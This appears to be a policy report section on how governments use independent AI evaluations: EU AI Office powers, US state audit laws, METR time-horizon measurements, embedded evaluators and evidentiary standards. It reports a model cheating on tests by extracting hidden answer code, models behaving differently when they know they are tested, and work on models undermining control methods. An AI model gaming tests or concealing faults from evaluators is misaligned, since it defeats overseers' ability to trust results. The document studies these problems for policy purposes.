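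The code also requires signatories to send a safety report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They have to attach any available reports from external evaluators or explain why there were none. Although the developer still chooses the evaluator, outside findings can reach the regulator in a document that its staff already expect, an advantage that the intelligence agencies' prediction market never had.

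### The AI Office and its scientific panel

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and fine companies. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

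The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the Office doesn't have to do all the testing itself. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to provide technical help with AI safety. Most covered a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. If it can repeat some of the developers' tests, it will be more likely to catch misleading results.

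A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national regulators, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert must give reasons, and the Commission may respond by demanding information or evaluating the model.

The panel's power to raise an alarm unprompted is an advantage over the FDA's advisory committees, which can't meet unless the agency asks them to. But under the Act, the Commission can investigate after an alert and doesn't have to. Requiring it to publish its reasons for not investigating would put more pressure on officials and still leave them the final decision.

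### How the EU has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. According to Mondaq, one set asked about safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their models' training data.

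If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Office can then evaluate the model. Officials who ask about external evaluations at least treat them as relevant to whether a company has obeyed the law.

In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

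As of late November, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament were still urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needed more capacity to check developers' claims about their own test results. So far, the only documented use of these powers has been to gather information, and it is too early to say whether outside evaluations will change a decision.

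The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. The EU's process is much slower, but a published law sets out its steps, so companies can see what might come next. The AI Office has also begun to brief other EU bodies on technical developments. In November it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to a forum that advises on the Act. If the review becomes regular, outside evaluators will have another established document that could use their findings.

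### Illinois's annual audit

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to pass a safety law for large AI developers. The law is the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a threshold of computing power.

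The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, describes any significant lapses, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

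As under the White House Accord, the auditor doesn't have to test what a model can do. The developer also writes the framework it must follow, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model, just as the 737 MAX was "compliant and not safe". The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risks, and the developer must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but neither provision sets a minimum amount of outside testing.

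The Illinois law gives the auditor some independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't tie the fee to the result. But the developer picks the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so the law, like the Accord, lacks the main safeguards from the Gujarat experiment.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The law doesn't require either office to assess the audit, reply to it or order changes. But both offices must review reports of accidents and near misses ("critical safety incidents"), which developers have to submit within 72 hours. From 2029 the emergency agency also has to send the governor and legislature an annual summary of the incidents, along with any recommended changes to the law.

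The attorney general can still use an audit as evidence. A version of the bill passed by one chamber of the Illinois General Assembly set civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failure to have an audit counted as a violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so developers may worry more about the published summary than about the fine.

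Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead, if the emergency agency finds that the standard meets certain conditions, including an equivalent requirement for independent audits. The White House Accord would probably not qualify in its present form because it is voluntary.

### California and New York

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The Governor of California (2025) announced that it would let companies and the public report possible safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also requires developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any.

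In September 2026 California added two laws about outside evaluators. One of them, AB 1405, orders the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, to create a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody will then be able to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors may not accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register.

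A registered auditor gives its report to the company it audits. The agency collects information only about the auditors, so officials won't learn from the register what the audits found. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget.

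The second law, SB 813, takes effect in January 2027 and creates a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI models. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the Government Operations Agency will set requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups on safety standards. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed an earlier version that would have created a commission on AI standards and safety. A specialist commission might have developed more expertise than a general administrative agency, but it would also have needed funding.

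According to the committee's analysis, California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit. A 2025 version of the bill limited the register to audits that a state law requires, according to the same committee's *AB 1405*. If the final law kept that definition, California has written rules for auditors before requiring many audits. That order may still make sense, since Illinois will need competent auditors in 2028 and has no register.

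New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The table shows what each state's agencies get and what they have to do with it:

| Law | What agencies receive | What agencies must do |
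|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Redacted audits, incident reports, summaries of risks from developers' internal use of models | Review incident reports and summarise them each year |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Summarise incidents and recommend updates to the law each year |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors' registration details, complaints about auditors | Run and publish the register |
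| California SB 813 | Input from working groups | Set requirements for verification organisations |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports, developers' disclosures | Publish an annual report |

The duties in the last column mostly involve collecting and publishing information. An annual report can change how legislators understand a problem, and California's recommendations could lead to a better law. None of the five laws requires an agency to act if an outside evaluator finds that a model is dangerous.

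In 2021 New York City required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18, though they couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

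### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also receive outside evidence about AI through the *International AI Safety Report*, which countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 agreed to support. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the project, and UK AISI provides the staff who coordinate it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

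The report summarises published research and doesn't test any models. It is useful to busy officials because someone has already compared and weighed many scattered results. The first edition used Epoch AI's projections in its discussion of whether developers could keep increasing their computing power until 2030, and the 2026 edition draws on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. An agency that has never heard of Epoch AI or METR may still come across their work in the report.

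About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the AI report, but its writers had the final say over its content. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. That takes time and can weaken the wording, but it makes the result harder for a government to disown later. The AI report gave up some of that commitment in exchange for its writers' independence. The United States, which had taken part in the first edition, did not back the second.

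The report makes no policy recommendations, and no government has a duty to respond to it, so its influence will probably be mostly conceptual. That influence may still be considerable, since Haas argued that experts have the most influence when a problem is new and governments are unsure of their own interests.

These channels overlap. Bengio also advises UK AISI and helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code. People who move between the projects can quickly carry good ideas from one government to another. But if they share a mistake, officials in London and Brussels may each take the other's agreement as independent confirmation.

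## Which of these conditions hold for independent AI evaluations?

Governments now receive AI evaluations through voluntary agreements, laws and published reports, but few evaluations have visibly changed what an agency does. There seems to be no systematic comparison of agencies that adopted them with agencies that did not, so most predictions about what would increase adoption rely on analogies with other fields. These analogies are weakest where AI differs from rivers, storms and budgets: developers control access to the models, results go out of date within months, past accuracy is hard to score, models may recognise that they are being tested, and governments classify some findings.

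### A decision that depends on the result

An agency can use a result most easily when it already knows what it would do differently if the number were higher or lower. The operators at Lake Mendocino face such a choice throughout the winter. AI policy has few such choices. Executive Order 14409 created one, but its threshold is classified and it gives third-party evaluators no role.

The best-known third-party measurement has no official decision attached to it. METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

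chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Many people rely on this number. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. This influence is mostly conceptual. Officials can learn from the chart that AI is improving quickly, but not what to do when a model reaches 10 or 100 hours.

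Agencies could set thresholds in advance, as developers already do for themselves. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for a model's ability to improve AI, and Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. At Lake Mendocino, the steering committee proposed specifying how much forecasts had to improve before operators could rely on them more. If the analogy holds, an agency with a similar rule would make the hard choice before it knew which company would be hurt. The rule would also give officials who followed it some protection from blame.

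A threshold also needs someone with the authority to say that a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that after METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic had set the threshold itself, so no agency had to decide whether she was right.

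### Three time horizons for one model

The main drawback of a fixed threshold is that someone has to define it precisely, and a small difference in the definition can reverse the outcome. Suppose a government reviews a model before release if its time horizon is above 40 hours. This rule is hypothetical, but the measurements below are real.

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

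| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Review at 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. But if b in the formula were 1, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would finish a 40-hour task 22 percent of the time, and one with a 71-hour horizon would finish it 64 percent of the time.

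Each method has a reasonable argument for it. A company that wants software written properly should count cheating as failure. A security agency might see the theft of hidden code as a display of the skill it worries about, although stealing the answer to a long task is different from being able to do the task. Leaving out these attempts avoids this disagreement but removes data from several of the most informative long tasks.

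The intervals are another problem, since the one around the 71-hour estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. If the rule required a review whenever the top of the interval reached 40 hours, the government would review the model whether METR counted cheating as failure or left it out. If the whole interval had to lie above 40 hours, the government would not review the model in either case. The suite also has few tasks near the threshold. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

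METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level. An agency with a mechanical rule would have had to pick a number, so it would need to specify in advance which tasks count, how to score cheating, how to treat uncertainty, and who decides doubtful cases. Reviewing every doubtful case would be cautious but would delay some harmless models.

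### Culture and blame

AI evaluations probably meet less cultural resistance than crowd forecasts because they threaten officials' status less. Intelligence analysts resisted crowd forecasts that competed with judgements they had spent years learning to make, but few officials have comparable experience with frontier AI.

Fear of blame seems more likely to carry over. Rayner and colleagues found that water managers expected little credit if a new method worked and severe criticism if it failed. By analogy, an official who delayed a model because of a METR result would be in trouble if the result turned out to depend on a scoring choice. The Commerce Department acted quickly on Fable 5, so this fear doesn't always prevent action. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, officials may also expect more blame for doing too little.

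Intelligence officials also wanted to see the reasoning behind a number, and AI evaluators often can't show it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The eleven-week investigation used confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI might account for 80 percent of the acceleration, though this share was uncertain. Mowshowitz gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up.

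METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Officials can therefore read that progress has nearly doubled in speed but can't examine most of the evidence for this. If they resemble the intelligence staff whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed, many will hesitate to rely on the finding.

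One possible remedy is to give the public a redacted report and the responsible agency the full one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes this for a range of safety documents. The agency would need secure systems and people who can understand the material, and companies would have to accept the risk of a leak.

### Results that age within months

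Some existing procedures already allow for outside AI evaluations. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to attach external reports to the safety reports they send to the AI Office, and the US General Services Administration is adding tests to its purchasing. The letters that American cities kept sending suggest, by analogy, that using these existing documents would work better than creating a new committee.

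AI evaluation results go out of date quickly. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. About seven months later, even the lowest of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was four times as long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. An annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require, could therefore mislead an official about current models even if it was accurate when it was done.

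A routine for AI therefore has to specify how the agency gets new results, as well as where it uses them. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub solved a similar problem by having teams submit a standard file every week. An AI version might require a new result for each major model, in a fixed format, with the date and the exact version tested. The repeated testing would need funding.

The tests also have to change, which makes old and new results harder to compare. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If an agency's threshold refers to the old tasks, the agency has to restate it for the new ones or keep using a test that is too easy for the best models.

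### Expertise without a record of past accuracy

UK AISI, CAISI and the NSA have staff who can judge an outside evaluation. Most agencies don't and will probably have to borrow this expertise, as Jamaica's weather service did from the US National Hurricane Center.

Even expert staff will find AI evaluations harder to check than hurricane forecasts. The Hurricane Center can compare each forecast with the path the storm took, but a capability test has no later event to check it against. The nearest substitute is to compare test results with what models achieve in real work, and in the first comparisons the two did not match well.

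OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. On METR's tests, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol completed half the tasks that would take a person about 11 hours, even when cheating counted as failure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research.

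This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and OpenAI had to estimate how long a person would need, but the direction of the gap is plausible. METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could check, and companies can train models most easily on that kind of task. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agency should therefore check which kind of task a result covers before using it to predict jobs lost or research automated.

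Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that models may act differently when they know they are being tested. Hurricane forecasters don't have this problem, because observing a storm doesn't change its course. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults could be safer or merely better at hiding them, and that evaluators can't tell which from pre-release tests without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

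Secrecy makes outside checking even harder. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research centres to assess the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. These are nonprofit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

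Liu acknowledges that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts. The centres would be outside the NSA but would still depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to. The Lewis group set an encouraging precedent when it told regulators which parts of the Reactor Safety Study to trust. But the group published its report, which an assessor of classified tests might not be able to do.

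Staff exchanges could build expertise inside ordinary agencies. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofit organisations. An evaluator who spent a year in a health department would learn which decisions it makes, and an official who spent a year at an evaluation organisation would learn how scoring choices affect results. The Canadian trial of knowledge brokers found no clear benefit, but it isn't a close analogy because its one broker was spread too thinly. An exchange would take a scarce expert away from the evaluation organisation for a year. It could also create conflicts of interest if the person on exchange hoped to work for a developer later.

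### Who lets the evaluators in, and who pays them

Sonoma Water did not need anyone's permission to forecast rain. An AI evaluator depends on the developer for the model, and often for the data and staff needed to interpret the results. The terms vary widely:

| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model and its written reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the report |
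| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, limited to agreed questions and models | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under the older kind of agreement. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

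Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise, independence and access, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that they must be free to publish. METR's team can talk to Anthropic's staff much as colleagues would, except about subjects such as customer data and model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

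OpenAI's scheme is more limited. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

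In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that the program fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to speak to employees. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

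Even a generous arrangement of this kind ties evaluators to developers and leaves out the agencies that might use the results. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, while METR can only publish. Haas argued that experts' influence lasts when members of their network hold posts inside government. If that applies here, embedded evaluators will have more effect on agencies when they also brief officials regularly and some of them later join those agencies. Evaluators who share offices with a company may also adopt its assumptions, as SAGE's members came to share each other's.

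Evaluators can also depend on AI companies financially. METR is currently well funded, with around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, about seven times CAISI's annual budget. AI companies gave it free computing during its early work with them, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Smaller evaluators may have to sell their services to the companies they assess. Auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the companies they audited routinely falsified their reports.

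Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. They argue that private auditors will matter more because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise.

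The clearinghouse proposal is the one most like the Gujarat reforms, which reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. But audits were mandatory for the Gujarat factories, whereas AI developers could opt out, and the riskiest ones might. The Gujarat researchers also repeated some of the measurements, so by analogy a clearinghouse would need the staff and access to repeat some AI tests. It would also require funding before it earned any fees, and strict accreditation could exclude new evaluators when there are already too few. A federal clearinghouse might come under the same political pressure as the agencies it is meant to supplement.

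### An opening, and what it can't supply

The political opening is the condition that AI evaluations meet most clearly at the end of 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says involved a "loss of control". OpenAI connects its embedded assessments to the White House Accord. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic has led to calls for new laws.

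In Kingdon's terms, agencies have an opening to adopt independent AI evaluations, because there is a problem, political attention, and a stock of proposals. The closest analogy, nuclear risk assessment, suggests that an opening will not be enough. After Three Mile Island, regulators took 16 years to adopt a general policy on using risk assessment, partly because they lacked data, trained staff and guidance. Agencies that oversee AI lack the same things, and their tests become obsolete faster.

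The Lewis group had warned regulators about the Reactor Safety Study's weak numbers before the accident. METR's warnings about its own measurements and Naam's critique could likewise alert an agency to weaknesses if it has to choose a test in a hurry.

### Duties that fall on the agency

The legal duty condition is only partly met, because the laws in force mostly impose duties on companies rather than on government agencies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses a rule's legal force separately from the resources of the institution that has to apply it.

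The experience of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility suggests that when an accredited evaluator reports a serious danger, the responsible agency could be required to say within a set time what it will do and why. Officials would still make the decision. Responding would take staff time, and agencies might reply with standard paragraphs. If the duty applied only to evaluations that an agency had requested, the agency might stop requesting them, much as the FDA now convenes fewer advisory committees.

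A law that went further, and let any model with a passing grade go on sale, would risk repeating the history of credit ratings. A pass would become valuable whether or not it was accurate, and developers would look for lenient evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Neutral assignment of evaluators and repeat testing would both reduce this danger. For repeat testing to be possible, the law would have to require developers to keep a copy of the version tested, since they may later change the model.

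### How much evidence should policy wait for?

Even an agency with expertise, a routine and a legal duty has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do without it.

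There are good reasons for this position. A rule that keeps a model off the market deprives people of its benefits, and the danger may turn out to be small. In the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic found that less capable models could reproduce the work that had alarmed officials. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have also argued that estimates of the risk from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

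Casper and colleagues reply that if governments wait for evidence, they may never get it. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers neglect effects that are hard to measure, and some tests of a model's harmlessness mostly reflect its general ability. A good record can also be misleading, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

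The reply distinguishes two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as whether they may release a model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, report incidents or obtain an independent risk assessment. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which usually cost less and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments.

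They also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such interests, but the argument for strong evidence doesn't depend on who makes it.

Either the two sides have since moved closer, or they were never as far apart as their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions, and the 2024 article had already called for incident reporting and monitoring. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani and 19 colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supported disclosure, third-party assessment and incident reporting. California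 passed SB 53 three months later.

The cost-loss rule helps show what they still disagree about. Suppose an AI accident would cost $10 billion. If banning a model costs $2 billion and would certainly prevent the accident, the ban is worthwhile when the probability of the accident exceeds 20 percent. If a reporting rule costs $10 million and would also prevent it, the threshold is only 0.1 percent, which is the argument for adopting process rules even when the evidence is weak.

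But a report can prevent an accident only if someone acts on it. If reports led to preventive action in only 1 case out of 50, the expected loss prevented would fall to $200 million and the threshold would rise to 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but Feldman and March described the same problem in organisations that asked for more information before using what they had. The case for process rules is therefore strongest when an agency has the staff, the routine and the duty to use what it receives.

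More agreement among scientists might also narrow the dispute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that one of the field's main research conferences take the lead in building it. Haas's theory suggests that a consensus would make the experts more persuasive to governments. SAGE's early mistakes suggest that any consensus should include a published account of who disagrees and why.
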